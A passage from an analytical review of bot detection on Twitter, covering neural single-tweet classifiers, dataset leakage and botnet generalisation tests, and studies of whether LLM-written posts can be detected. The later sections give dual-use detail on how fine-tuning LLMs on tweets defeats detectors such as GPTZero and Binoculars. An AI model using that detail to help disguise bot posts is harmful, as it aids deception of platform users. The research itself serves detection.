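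A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes these vectors one at a time and updates a memory after each:

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,\tilde c_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\tanh(c_t)$$

Here *c*ₜ is the memory after word *t*, *c̃*ₜ is the new information from that word, and *h*ₜ is the output. The gates *f*ₜ, *i*ₜ and *o*ₜ, which lie between 0 and 1, control how much old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much of the memory to pass on. The network computes the gates and the new information from the current word's vector and its previous output, using weights it adjusts during training.

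Suppose one memory value is 0.8, the new information is -0.4 and *i*ₜ is 0.5. If *f*ₜ is 0.9, the memory becomes 0.72 - 0.20 = 0.52. If *f*ₜ is 0.1, it becomes 0.08 - 0.20 = -0.12. Because the gates depend on the previous output, the same word can change the memory differently depending on the words before it.

After processing the last word of a tweet, the LSTM outputs 32 numbers. These pass through two layers, of 128 and 64 units, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. The network's final output classifies the tweet. The LSTM's memory resets before the next tweet, so the network doesn't use the sequence of an account's posts.

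A second version, the "contextual LSTM", adds the six counts to the 32 numbers before the two final layers. An extra output directly after the LSTM predicts the same label and contributes 20% of the training loss, so that the LSTM is also trained to classify tweets from the text alone.

| Network | Numbers per word vector | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 50 | 95.53% | 0.9567 |
| Text and counts | 25 | 95.67% | 0.9585 |
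| Text and counts | 50 | 96.18% | 0.9627 |
| Text and counts | 100 | 96.18% | 0.9626 |
| Text and counts | 200 | 96.33% | 0.9643 |

Kudugunta and Ferrara write that the counts reduce the error rate by nearly 20%, but that figure compares the first row with the last, which also has longer word vectors. When both versions use 50 numbers per word, the counts reduce the error rate from 4.47% to 3.82%, or about 15%. In both comparisons, nearly all of the accuracy comes from the text.

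As with the resampled counts, the AUC values are probably balanced accuracies, since a classifier that is right 95.5% of the time would normally have an AUC of about 0.99. If so, and if 29% of the test tweets came from bots, the text-only network caught 96% of bot tweets and wrongly flagged 4.7% of human ones. These rates nearly match those of the hypothetical detector whose precision fell to 20% when 1% of posts came from bots.

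### What word order can add

"Not cheap, but great" and "Cheap, but not great" have the same words, word-class shares and average word length, so the features discussed in earlier sections hardly distinguish them. An LSTM can distinguish them because it processes words in order, and "not" changes its memory right before "cheap" in the first post and right before "great" in the second.

Bots may differ from people in similar ways. A program that publishes headlines might always write the headline, then a link, then a hashtag, while a person might put the hashtag in the middle of a sentence. Both posts have one link and one hashtag, but in a different order.

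Sequences also avoid the sampling problem that makes averages unreliable in short texts. Twelve words are too few to measure someone's usual share of nouns, but a single phrase can be strong evidence. If a phrase appears in 2% of bot posts and 0.01% of human posts, one occurrence multiplies the odds of a bot by 200. Any one phrase helps classify only a few posts, but a network trained on millions of tweets can learn thousands of such phrases.

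A network could plausibly succeed where averages fail, and Kudugunta and Ferrara offer some evidence from inside theirs. One of its 32 output values was typically around -0.6 for bot tweets and close to 0 for human tweets, and most of the others also differed between the classes. They suggest that these values may correspond to linguistic features, but any network that separates two classes well will have internal values that differ between them, whatever clues it uses.

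They also didn't test a classifier given the same words without their order, so the high score may come mostly from which words the tweets contain.

### Pretrained language models on single tweets

In *Understanding Transformers for Bot Detection in Twitter*, Garcia-Silva, Berrio and Gomez-Perez (2021) used 600,000 tweets from accounts that four people had labelled by hand. Each tweet was given the label of its account. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, two language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and tested them on 100,000 of the tweets. To interpret each word, BERT uses the words on both sides of it, while GPT-2 uses only the words before it.

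The baseline was a linear classifier that used only the words of a tweet, without their order. Preprocessing reduced each word to its dictionary form and removed very common words, which left little information about grammar.

| Classifier | F-score |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI's code | 0.863 |
| GPT-2, Transformers library | 0.851 |
| BERT, Transformers library | 0.844 |
| BERT, Google's code | 0.839 |
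| Words without order | 0.803 |

The best language model scored six points higher than the word-list baseline. Some of that gain may come from word order, but the models also used common words and punctuation, which the baseline lacked, and what they had learned from other text. Most of the useful information was in the choice of words. The difference between GPT-2 and BERT is too small to show that either is better, since two implementations of GPT-2 differed by more than a point.

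In the same study, Garcia-Silva and colleagues grouped the models' internal vectors for 3,000 words by similarity and checked how well the groups matched parts of speech. After fine-tuning on bot detection, BERT's groups matched less well, while GPT-2 retained this grammatical information. BERT still scored 0.84, so a model can lose some of it and remain a fairly good detector. GPT-2's small lead is compatible with grammar helping a little, but the two models differ in many other ways.

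BERT and GPT-2 are more powerful than the 2018 LSTM, yet they made about three times as many errors. This suggests that the LSTM's 95.5% score depended a good deal on its data, but it doesn't show that the LSTM is better, because the two datasets contained different bots and people.

Other detectors combine text with further information. In *Are You Human?*, Dukić, Keča and Stipić found that extra features improved a BERT-based detector, much as the six counts improved the LSTM. *RoGBot* (2025) uses BERT to turn each tweet into a vector, then merges an account's vectors into one, so reading single tweets is only a step towards judging the account.

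A detector can also score very highly without using any text. *Towards a language independent Twitter bot* describes a classifier that used only the metadata Twitter supplies with each tweet and correctly labelled about 98.2% of the tweets in its test. It was trained on Finnish and Swedish tweets to recognise automatically generated wording rather than accounts that pose as people. The result does not show how well the classifier would detect advanced bots, but it does show that comparing accuracy figures from different datasets can mislead.

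### An account that once mentioned an earthquake

Kudugunta and Ferrara's accounts come from cresci-2017, which also includes fake followers. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, tested how complex a classifier has to be to do well on this dataset and ten others. They trained decision trees, which sort accounts using a series of yes-or-no questions, with at most four questions per account.

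On cresci-2017, a decision tree with a single question was 98% accurate. It labelled an account human if the account had ever used the word "earthquake", and a bot otherwise. A tree with a different single question did equally well. The best published result found was about two points higher and came from a neural network that used text. Labelling every account a bot would have been 76% accurate, but the balanced accuracy on this dataset was also high, at 0.97.

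The rule works because of how the researchers found the human accounts. Cresci and colleagues had described these accounts as a random sample of users who answered a question. Hays and colleagues inspected several of them and found that each had tweeted the word "earthquake" and then received an automated reply asking for more information. The dataset's creators later confirmed that the data came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter. The bots did not come from that project, so few of them had used the word.

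In their 2023 reply, Cresci and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the classifier uses information about how the data was selected or labelled. They object that it is unfair to compare a trivial rule fitted to one dataset, such as the earthquake rule, with detectors built for general use. That objection is reasonable, but they also accept that such a comparison can reveal biases in a dataset, and they warn that a detector may score very well by exploiting them. Both sides therefore agree that a high score on known accounts doesn't establish that a detector will recognise new bots.

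The earthquake rule applies to whole accounts and can't explain the score on single tweets. Under the rule, an account counts as human if it uses the word even once in thousands of tweets. Even if each of the 3,474 genuine accounts had used the word in ten tweets, it would appear in just 0.4% of the human tweets. A tweet-level classifier needs clues that occur far more often.

### Language, topics and dates

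Language is a more likely clue to which tweets came from bots. The Rome retweeters published 1,610,176 of the 3,457,344 bot tweets, or 47%. They promoted an Italian politician, so many of their tweets were probably in Italian, while Cresci and colleagues state that the genuine accounts tweeted in English. Kudugunta and Ferrara don't report the tweets' language or say that they controlled for it.

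A network could easily use this difference. Italian words mostly appear near other Italian words, so GloVe probably gives them vectors unlike those of English words. The network would then need only one or two words to recognise the language.

Language could account for much of the score, but something else must also have separated the bot tweets from the human ones. Suppose every tweet from the Rome retweeters was in Italian and every other tweet was in English. A classifier that flagged all Italian tweets would catch 47% of the bot tweets and no human ones. Its accuracy would be 84.4%, compared with 70.8% for one that never flags anything. To reach 95.5% overall, it would still have to label 94.8% of the English tweets correctly, and labeling them all human would be right for only 81.9%.

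The topics of the tweets may have helped identify the bots. The Amazon advertisers published 41% of the bot tweets and the Talnts promoters 12%. Tags replace the links and hashtags in these tweets, but words about products or freelance work remain. The copied quotations also remain, and they may have helped if these accounts posted them more often than people did.

Experiments on other kinds of text have found that classifiers quickly pick up such clues. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using data in which certain actors' names were associated with one verdict. When 0.3% of the training reviews contained such a name, the classifier recognised 70% of unaltered negative reviews, but only 33% of negative reviews that mentioned an actor associated with positive ones. When the share was 1%, it misclassified every review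 that mentioned an actor associated with the opposite verdict. The Talnts promoters' tweets alone make up 3.6% of Kudugunta and Ferrara's data, although not all of these tweets mention the app.

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) found that BERT was vulnerable to every type of shortcut tested, and that increasing a model's size did not always make it more resistant.

The dates of the tweets differ too. According to *BotShape* (2023), the genuine accounts' tweets run until 20 April 2015, but the social spambots' last tweet is from 26 May 2014. Any tweet about a match at the 2014 World Cup, which began in June, must therefore have come from a genuine account. How much this helps a classifier depends on how many human tweets fall in the last eleven months. There could be many, because Twitter supplied only an account's most recent 3,200 tweets, and an active user can post that many in a year.

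We can only infer from the data whether the network used any of these differences. One could check by comparing English-language bot tweets with English-language human tweets from the same months, or by measuring accuracy separately for each group of bots. Kudugunta and Ferrara report neither check.

### The same accounts in training and testing

Kudugunta and Ferrara don't describe how they divided tweets between training and test data, and this division may also have raised the score. The simplest method is to assign tweets at random, for example 80% to training and 20% to testing. A person with 2,400 tweets would then have about 1,920 in the training data and 480 in the test data. Even an account with only ten tweets would have about a one in ten million chance of having them all in the test data. Nearly every test tweet would therefore come from an account whose other tweets the network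 had trained on.

If the training data includes tweets from someone who tweets every day about the same band, with the same spelling mistakes, the network can easily label that person's other tweets. It learns that tweets about this band with these mistakes were labeled "human", which doesn't help it classify tweets from a new account.

The human tweets may also come from fewer people than it appears. *BotShape* reports that only 1,083 of the 3,474 genuine accounts have any tweets in the dataset. Shevtsov and colleagues count about 2.8 million human tweets in the public release, an average of about 2,600 for each of those accounts. Kudugunta and Ferrara list 8.4 million, the total from the 2017 study, so they may have had a fuller version.

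Keeping each account entirely in one part of the data would prevent this, but it wouldn't be enough for the Rome retweeters. When hundreds of accounts retweet the same message, assigning accounts at random puts most of the copies in the training data and the rest in the test data. The network can then recognise a test tweet word for word, even though it comes from an account that isn't in the training data.

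| How the researchers divide the data | What a test tweet may still share with the training data |
|---|---|
| By tweet | The account, the bot network and the exact text |
| By account | The bot network and the exact text |
| By bot network | For human tweets, the way the researchers found the people |

Garcia-Silva and colleagues don't explain how they divided their tweets either, but human accounts supplied 55.9% of the training tweets and 55.7% of the test tweets. Assigning individual tweets at random would produce such a close match. Assigning whole accounts rarely would, because some accounts have many more tweets than others and the test data would contain only a few hundred accounts. Unless the researchers matched the shares deliberately, the same accounts probably appear in both sets, and the F-score of 0.86 may be too high as well.

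It isn't clear how much the LSTM gained from accounts that appeared in both the training and test data. The effect could be small, because tweets are short and many contain nothing personal. But the error rate was only 4.5%, and a modest gain from these accounts could have raised accuracy from 90% to 95%.

### Bots from a network the detector has never seen

A stricter test leaves out an entire source of data during training. Hays and colleagues did this with ten datasets, training a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on nine and testing it on the tenth. For seven of the ten, the balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.62, not much better than guessing. On new accounts from the nine training datasets, the same classifiers scored between 0.71 and 0.83.

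The classifiers scored higher on the other three datasets, with 0.77 on one about the 2018 US midterm elections, 0.83 on cresci-2015 and 0.84 on cresci-2017. The two cresci datasets share some fake followers, and Hays and colleagues suggest that similar collection methods explain the midterm result.

These classifiers used only an account's numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets and list memberships. Their failure shows how differently the datasets represent bots and people, but it doesn't show that a text classifier would also fail.

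Results from a detector that does use text also vary greatly between datasets. Shevtsov and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-based text detector separately on each dataset and report F1 scores of 0.943 on cresci-2017, 0.731 on TwiBot-20 and 0.205 on TwiBot-22. These scores aren't fully comparable, since flagging every account as a bot would give about 0.86 on cresci-2017 and 0.72 on TwiBot-20. Compared with that baseline, the detector learned something useful from cresci-2017 but almost nothing from TwiBot-20.

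Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) introduced a similar test for groups of bots in *LOBO*, short for "leave one botnet out". A botnet is a group of bots under common control. They collected more than 1.5 million bots of about 20 kinds and trained a classifier on 500 accounts from each of the larger groups, plus an equal number of people. Then they removed one group from the training data and measured how many of its bots the classifier still caught.

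With all the groups in the training data, accuracy was about 94%. For groups left out of training, the classifier caught 57.5% of the bots on average, and the results ranged from 98% to less than 1%. The worst result was for the Talnts promoters, of whom it caught 0.7%. (Echeverría and colleagues describe this group as the Rome retweeters, but it has 3,320 accounts, and there were only 991 Rome retweeters.)

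In a follow-up test, the classifier caught 72% of the same Talnts promoters when its training data included eight of them, and 95% when it included 32. It evidently learned to recognize this group rather than bots in general. A classifier can therefore score almost perfectly on a botnet it was trained on and still miss almost all of a new one.

This classifier didn't process the wording of tweets. Its 30 features covered the profile, the numbers of links, hashtags and mentions, the average tweet length, and how much an account's tweets differed from one another, measured by average edit distance. In *How to Protect the Public Opinion Against New Types of Bots?*, Reubold, Escher and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with a detector that does process wording. It converts each tweet into a vector with BERTweet, a version of BERT trained on English tweets, and combines the account's vectors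 with 33 measures of behaviour.

The table shows the results for each of the three groups of social spambots when that group was left out of the training data. Accuracy was measured on test sets with equal numbers of bots and people.

| Group left out | Echeverría and colleagues: recall | Reubold and colleagues, behaviour only: accuracy | Reubold and colleagues, behaviour and text: accuracy | Reubold and colleagues, behaviour and text: recall |
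|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome retweeters | 49.2% | 76.3% | 94.9% | 98.7% |
| Talnts promoters | 0.7% | 87.1% | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| Amazon advertisers | not tested | 74.5% | 91.9% | 97.1% |

Across all 20 groups, average accuracy was 71.9% with behaviour alone and 88.6% with text added. Reubold and colleagues compare the 88.6% with 56.5% for the older classifier, but the 56.5% is recall rather than accuracy, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. The new detector's average recall was 85.6%, which is still much higher.

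This is the best evidence that text contains information about bots beyond the habits of one network. But text worked well only when combined with behaviour, and the researchers dropped their text-only version after early experiments because it performed worst. The detector also classified whole accounts, usually with many tweets.

The researchers did simulate giving the detector fewer tweets. One tweet was enough for some kinds of bot, but on average the detector needed about 20 to approach its full accuracy, and more for social spambots. The researchers acknowledge that these results, including the one-tweet result, are biased upwards, because they reduced the number of tweets but still estimated the behaviour measures from the account's full history.

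Leaving out a botnet also doesn't change the human accounts. Echeverría and colleagues found theirs by starting from a real user and following connections outward, which gave them about a million English-speaking users. Reubold and colleagues used the data published with that study, so the people in training and testing probably came from the same search. A detector could do well by learning what these people have in common and flagging everyone else. It might, for example, catch the Rome retweeters because they tweeted in Italian. Language is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since text helped almost as much with the Amazon advertisers. The detector also wrongly flagged roughly 10% to 15% of the people in these three tests, and it might flag a larger share of people found in another way.

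Tourille, Sow and Popescu (2022) found in *Automatic Detection of Bot-generated Tweets* that how well their single-tweet classifier generalised depended heavily on its training dataset. Adding automatically generated training data produced consistent gains, so a narrow dataset can be improved to some extent.

Kudugunta and Ferrara report no test on a group of bots absent from the training data, though their dataset would allow one. They could train the LSTM on tweets from the Rome and Amazon accounts, then test it on the 428,542 tweets from the Talnts promoters and on tweets from new people in the same language and period. If the network still caught about 96% of the bot tweets and wrongly flagged about 5% of the human ones, its score could hardly come from recognising familiar accounts, Italian text or shopping content. A large drop would mean that the original 95.5% mainly measured how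 well the network recognised these three operations.

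## Posts written by large language models

The social spambots of 2017 copied much of their material from people, so a detector had little chance of recognising those posts from the text. A bot that uses an LLM doesn't need to copy anyone, but the LLM may have writing habits of its own. If those habits appear in nearly every post, the bot could be easier to recognise from one tweet than a bot that reposts quotations.

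Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested how strong these habits are. They took 11,000 human tweets from existing datasets, 1,000 on each of eleven contested topics such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. All date from before March 2022, when few people used LLMs to write posts. They then generated 505,159 posts on the same topics with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models from Meta's Llama family. Each model wrote posts both as released and after fine-tuning on ordinary tweets. In the main comparison, a model wrote a tweet from a short description of a human tweet's topic and stance, so every generated tweet had a human counterpart.

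### Emojis, adverbs and word classes

Dawkins and colleagues measured how much each feature differed with an effect size, the rank-biserial correlation. For a random generated tweet and a random human tweet, it is

$$r=P(\text{generated has more})-P(\text{human has more})$$

If *r* is 1, every generated tweet has more of the feature than every human tweet, and if it is 0, neither kind tends to have more. A detector that uses only this feature has an AUC of (1 + *r*)/2.

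| Feature | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length in characters | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | -0.02 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | -0.29 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.21 | -0.03 |
| Nouns | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Links | -0.38 | -0.07 |
| Mentions | -0.47 | 0.11 |

Tweets by GPT-4o as released are easy to recognise. The number of emojis alone gives an AUC of 0.96, and length alone gives 0.80. Word classes are much weaker evidence, with an AUC of 0.63 for adverbs and 0.53 for nouns, the latter close to guessing. After fine-tuning, adverbs and emojis each give only about 0.53.

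Earlier bot studies didn't test part-of-speech features on single posts. These figures come close to such a test, although the label here is machine authorship rather than a bot account. In the 2019 PAN contest, Kovács and colleagues found that people used more adverbs and pronouns than bots, but here all four LLMs, as released, used more adverbs and first-person pronouns than people. A detector that had learned the 2019 pattern would count these as evidence of a human writer.

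Some of the differences have little to do with grammar. People often type "cant" without the apostrophe, and the program that counted contractions missed these, so part of the LLMs' apparent surplus of contractions is a measurement error. Llama-3-8B also used more verbs of thinking and feeling than people did, largely because it often started tweets with "Can't believe", a phrase a detector could search for directly.

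### Why a hashtag rule fails on another model

A detector trained on GPT-4o's tweets would learn that posts with more hashtags are more likely to be machine-written. The table shows the AUC of that rule for each generator, calculated from the published effect sizes.

| Generator | As released | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.37 |
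| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The rule that more hashtags mean a machine is useless for the smallest Llama model and worse than guessing for every fine-tuned model. Reversing the rule wouldn't help, because it would then have an AUC of 0.64 for fine-tuned GPT-4o but only 0.37 for the original GPT-4o. Interpreting the number of hashtags in a tweet would require knowing which model wrote it.

The change of sign may also depend on which human tweets the researchers used. Many came from datasets that other researchers had compiled by searching for hashtags. Every human tweet about feminism contains at least one of five hashtags, such as #FeminismIsAwful. The tweets used for fine-tuning covered random topics and probably had fewer hashtags. The fine-tuned models' tweets may therefore have resembled ordinary tweets quite well and differed only from this unusual comparison group. Dawkins and colleagues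 corrected for this in their detection tests. If a human tweet contained one of the search terms, they kept the pair only if the generated tweet did too. But they seem to have calculated the effect sizes from all 11,000 pairs, without this correction.

Even for GPT-4o as released, a method based on average hashtag rates would lead to the opposite conclusion from one that compares individual tweets. A randomly chosen GPT-4o tweet usually has more hashtags than a randomly chosen human one, but the average hashtag rate is higher for people (0.071 against 0.060). This is probably because some human tweets are mostly hashtags and many have none, while GPT-4o adds a moderate number to most of its tweets.

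*CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) measured how much a detector can gain from the way researchers assemble their data. Zhou and Zhan had a fine-tuned LLM, Qwen2.5-7B, write new posts from the facts in each of 3,000 human posts about nine disasters. A classifier that used only seven surface features, including retweet markers, hashtags, links, punctuation and length, separated the human posts from the generated ones with an AUC of 0.784. A neural detector adapted to disaster posts reached 0.733 on the same comparison. When Zhou and Zhan evened out the surface differences they had identified, the neural detector's AUC fell to 0.594, so more than half of its advantage over guessing had come from those differences.

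### Detectors with and without the generator's output

Dawkins and colleagues trained their strongest detector, a version of RoBERTa, on thousands of tweets from the same generator used in the test. They compared it with GPTZero, a commercial service, and Binoculars, a free method, both of which people can use without any training data. They first removed links and mentions from all tweets. Half of each test set was written by humans, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Each cell gives the accuracy on tweets from the released model, then on tweets from the version with the most fine-tuning.

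| Generator | Trained detector | GPTZero | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9%, 71.6% | 94.5%, 49.4% | 56.9%, 49.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.7%, 74.1% | 97.1%, 49.9% | 68.2%, 51.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.2%, 80.3% | 91.2%, 49.9% | 73.7%, 56.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.0%, 83.8% | 82.2%, 49.8% | 64.5%, 51.7% |

An LLM in its released form therefore gives a bot's posts a new textual feature that can usually be detected from one tweet. Fine-tuning removes much of this feature, but not all of it. After fine-tuning, GPTZero could no longer find any difference, but another detector was still right 71.6% of the time. By the bound on balanced accuracy, this requires a distance of at least 0.43 between the two kinds of tweet.

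A detector with 71.6% accuracy would still raise many false alarms. When Dawkins and colleagues set the trained detector to flag only 1% of human tweets, it caught all of GPT-4o's tweets but only 12.9% of those from the fine-tuned version. If 5% of the tweets in a feed came from the fine-tuned version, about 40% of the flags would be correct. None of the off-the-shelf detectors caught more than 5% of any fine-tuned model's tweets at this setting.

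The trained detector also had the advantage of learning from tweets by the same model it was tested on. A platform would rarely have this advantage, because an operator has no reason to publish a fine-tuned model. Dawkins and colleagues therefore trained the detector on one generator and tested it on another. It often remained accurate when both were released models. A detector trained on GPT-4o's tweets was 99.5% accurate on GPT-4o-mini's and 94.4% on Llama-3-8B's, but only 50.5% accurate on tweets from fine-tuned GPT-4o.

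Training the detector on tweets from a different fine-tuned model worked better. In this experiment, the detector for fine-tuned GPT-4o was 71.9% accurate when trained on that model's own tweets, and between 59.6% and 69.4% accurate when trained on tweets from another fine-tuned model. Across all eight fine-tuned models, using the best alternative model's tweets instead of the model's own lowered accuracy by between 2.5 and about 8 percentage points.

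Dawkins and colleagues conclude that detection isn't feasible with these methods if the exact fine-tuned model stays private. That seems too strong for the trained detector, whose performance fell fairly little with a good substitute for that model. But the researchers fine-tuned all the models on tweets from the same collection and used the same instructions. A stranger's model would probably differ more, and a platform wouldn't know which substitute was best.

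### Why short posts defeat off-the-shelf detectors

Binoculars illustrates the problem with short texts. It uses two language models and rests on the idea that an LLM's choice of words surprises another LLM less than a person's does. The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave it, so an unlikely word has a high value. In the form that Zhou and Zhan give, the score is

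$$B=\frac{-\frac1T\sum_t \log q_t(x_t)}{-\frac1T\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)\log q_t(v)}$$

Here *T* is the number of words, *x*ₜ is the word that actually appears at position *t*, and *p*ₜ and *q*ₜ are the probabilities that the two models give to every possible word *v* at that position. The numerator is the average surprise of the actual words. The denominator is the average surprise one would expect if the first model had chosen the words. A low ratio suggests a machine. (The models really work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.)

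A single unusual name can make a short machine-written post look human. Suppose the expected surprise is 3 at every position and a machine-written post of twelve words matches it exactly, so that *B* is 1. Replacing one word with an unusual surname that has a surprise of 9 raises the average to 3.5 and *B* to 1.17. In an essay of 600 words, the same change would raise *B* only to 1.003.

Zhou and Zhan tested three detection methods with models from five families: Binoculars, the related Fast-DetectGPT, and asking an LLM directly who wrote a post. The fourteen combinations of method and model had AUCs from 0.402 to 0.517. They then set each threshold to flag 5% of human posts in a separate set. At these thresholds, the best combination caught 3.6% of the machine-written posts in the test, less than the 5% expected from flagging posts at random at the intended rate.

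Trokhymovych and colleagues measured how length affects detection, using Reddit and Telegram messages that LLMs had written in imitation of particular users. The detector Binoculars had an AUC of 0.615 for messages under 50 characters and 0.780 for those over 150. Their best detector, which they had trained on this kind of text, had AUCs of 0.920 and 0.990. Both detectors did worse on short messages, but the trained one did better on the shortest messages than Binoculars did on the longest.

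### Human readers

People can't make up for the detectors' failures. Dawkins and colleagues recruited 250 people in the United States through a website for small paid tasks and had each of them label 30 tweets as human or AI-generated. One group saw tweets from GPT-4o as released, and the other saw tweets from the fine-tuned version. Both groups saw the same human tweets. Average accuracy was 61.2% in the first group and 53.9% in the second.

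These averages exclude 94 of the 250 participants, who failed a check by labelling at least one of two obviously machine-written tweets as human. One of those tweets began "As an AI assistant". The published figures therefore describe the more attentive readers. Participants said they looked for formal language, correct grammar, generic content and too many emojis and hashtags. These clues helped with GPT-4o but misled people about the fine-tuned model, for the same reason that they mislead a classifier.

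Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, found similar accuracy with whole conversations. They showed people a Reddit post followed by two discussions side by side, one real and one from an LLM, and asked which was real. The 203 participants who passed the attention checks were right in 61% of 1,205 comparisons. They were right more often when the LLM was GPT-4o (66%) than when it was Llama 3 70B (56%). Longer discussions, which contain far more text than one tweet, weren't reliably easier to judge.

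### Replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit

A bot that replies to people has a different task from one that writes tweets on a set topic. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write one-sentence replies imitating real users. They used 20 replies from each of 250 users on X, 492 on Reddit and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky. For each model, they trained a BERT classifier on its replies and an equal number of human ones.

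The classifier's accuracy was at least 85% for every model when the models had only a description of the user. It was still about 70% to 80% after attempts to make the replies more humanlike by giving the models more material from the user, fine-tuning them and selecting among several candidate replies. Replies on X were the hardest to detect, and those on Reddit were generally the easiest.

A second classifier, based on countable features, showed which of them distinguished the models' posts from people's. On X, the numbers of hashtags and emojis were among the best signals at first. After optimisation, average word length, a toxicity score and the share of capital letters were among the best instead. Optimisation can therefore change which features identify an LLM's posts, and a detector that kept counting hashtags would miss the change. Toxicity was an important signal on all three platforms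 both before and after optimisation, and afterwards especially on X and Reddit. Pagan and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do not reproduce people's emotional tone well.

Some of the differences may come from the instructions, which limited the models to one sentence. Nothing in the study's description suggests a similar limit on the human replies. Word count was initially among the strongest signals on Bluesky and Reddit. A bot with freer instructions might be harder to recognise by length.

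The replies with the most humanlike style, which were the hardest to detect, were also less similar in meaning to what the real user had written. This matters more to an operator who wants an account to make a particular argument than to one who only wants it to look like a real person's.

### Word classes in replies

*Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (Münker, Schwager and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at grammar, using replies to political tweets in English and German from the first half of 2023. For 1,000 tweets in each language, the study compared the real reply with one from the LLM Qwen3 8B as released and one from a version fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. Both versions received three of the user's earlier replies as input.

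Münker and colleagues combined word-class shares with counts of names and measures of sentence structure into an average profile for each kind of reply. They measured the similarity between two profiles as the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when all the features are in the same proportions. For English, the released model's profile had a similarity of 0.942 to the human one, and fine-tuning raised this to 0.982. For German, fine-tuning raised it from 0.950 to 0.975. The clearest word-class difference was in conjunctions such as "and" and "because", which they interpret as a sign that the released model writes more complex sentences than people do. Like a difference in noun shares, this is hard to see in one short reply.

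Münker and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell whether a single reply was written by a human, a released model or a fine-tuned model. The best classifier combined word frequencies, word vectors and all their linguistic measures. Its F1 score was about 0.8 for the released model's replies in both languages, but only 0.64 in English and 0.69 in German for the fine-tuned model's. Word frequencies alone scored 0.78 and 0.83 for the released model's replies, so grammar could have added little. For the fine-tuned model's English replies, the full combination raised the score from 0.50 to 0.64. Word classes may have contributed to that gain, but the published scores don't separate their effect from that of the word vectors and other measures.

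### Why the studies disagree about fine-tuning

| | Dawkins and colleagues | Pagan and colleagues | Münker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | Two GPT and two Llama models | Nine open models | Qwen3 8B |
| Task | Tweets on a given topic and stance | One-sentence replies in a user's style | Replies in a user's style |
| Platforms | X | X, Bluesky, Reddit | X |
| Detection of the most humanlike text | 72% to 84% accuracy | About 70% to 80% accuracy | F1 of 0.64 to 0.69, three classes |
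| Effect of fine-tuning | Much harder to detect | Mixed | Harder to detect |

For the most humanlike text, Dawkins and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of Pagan and colleagues, even though the two studies used different models and tasks. Both studies trained their detectors on other text from the same generator. The F1 scores of Münker and colleagues aren't directly comparable, because their classifier used three classes.

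The studies seem to disagree about fine-tuning, possibly because they tested different kinds of models. Pagan and colleagues call its effect mixed or adverse, and for some models it made replies easier to detect. But most of those models had not been through instruction tuning, the training that turns a language model into an assistant that follows requests. In the same study, fine-tuning made replies from the instruction-tuned models harder to detect. Dawkins and Münker and their colleagues used only instruction-tuned models, and their results fit this pattern. One plausible explanation is that instruction tuning gives a model a polished style that fine-tuning on tweets partly undoes, so a model without that style benefits less.

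Pagan and colleagues also added fine-tuning last, when the models already had samples of the user's writing to imitate. Dawkins and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a prompt that only asked for a tweet, which left much more room for improvement.

It is less clear whether larger models are harder to detect. Among the fine-tuned models that Dawkins and colleagues tested, GPT-4o was the hardest to detect and the smallest Llama the easiest. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that text from a model with 235 billion parameters was harder to detect than text from one with 8 billion, but the two models came from different developers, so something other than size may explain the difference. Pagan and colleagues found that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was no harder to detect than one with 8 billion. All of these models are older or smaller than the best models of late 2026, so the exact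 accuracy figures may already be out of date.

### The fox8 botnet

The posts in laboratory tests are reliably labeled but don't come from real bots. Yang and Menczer found an early example of a real botnet on Twitter through the ChatGPT refusals its accounts posted by accident. They named it fox8 after one of the websites the accounts promoted. The accounts posted mostly about cryptocurrency, used stolen selfies, and followed and replied to one another. Of the tweets that revealed them, 81% were refusals to write something harmful or hateful.

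Botometer detected almost none of these accounts. The 2023 version of GPTZero gave scores near zero even to tweets whose wording revealed that ChatGPT had written them. A classifier that OpenAI published in January 2023 recognised most of those tweets, but its scores for the bots' other tweets were spread over the whole range from 0 to 100.

Yang and Menczer averaged the scores that OpenAI's classifier gave each account's tweets, and compared the fox8 bots with an equal number of people. The bots averaged 57.7 and the people 48.6. With the threshold that worked best on these accounts, the F1 score was 0.84. They then applied the same threshold to 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, and it flagged 815, or 41%. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets. "Thank you" and "amen" both scored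 over 60, more than the average fox8 bot. OpenAI later withdrew the classifier because it was unreliable.

Researchers have since used the fox8 tweets to test newer detectors. Trokhymovych and colleagues trained several detectors on their imitation messages, then tested the detectors on single tweets from fox8 and from people. The table gives the AUC.

| Detector | Held-out messages of the same kind | Single fox8 tweets |
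|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted linguistic features | 0.858 | 0.602 |
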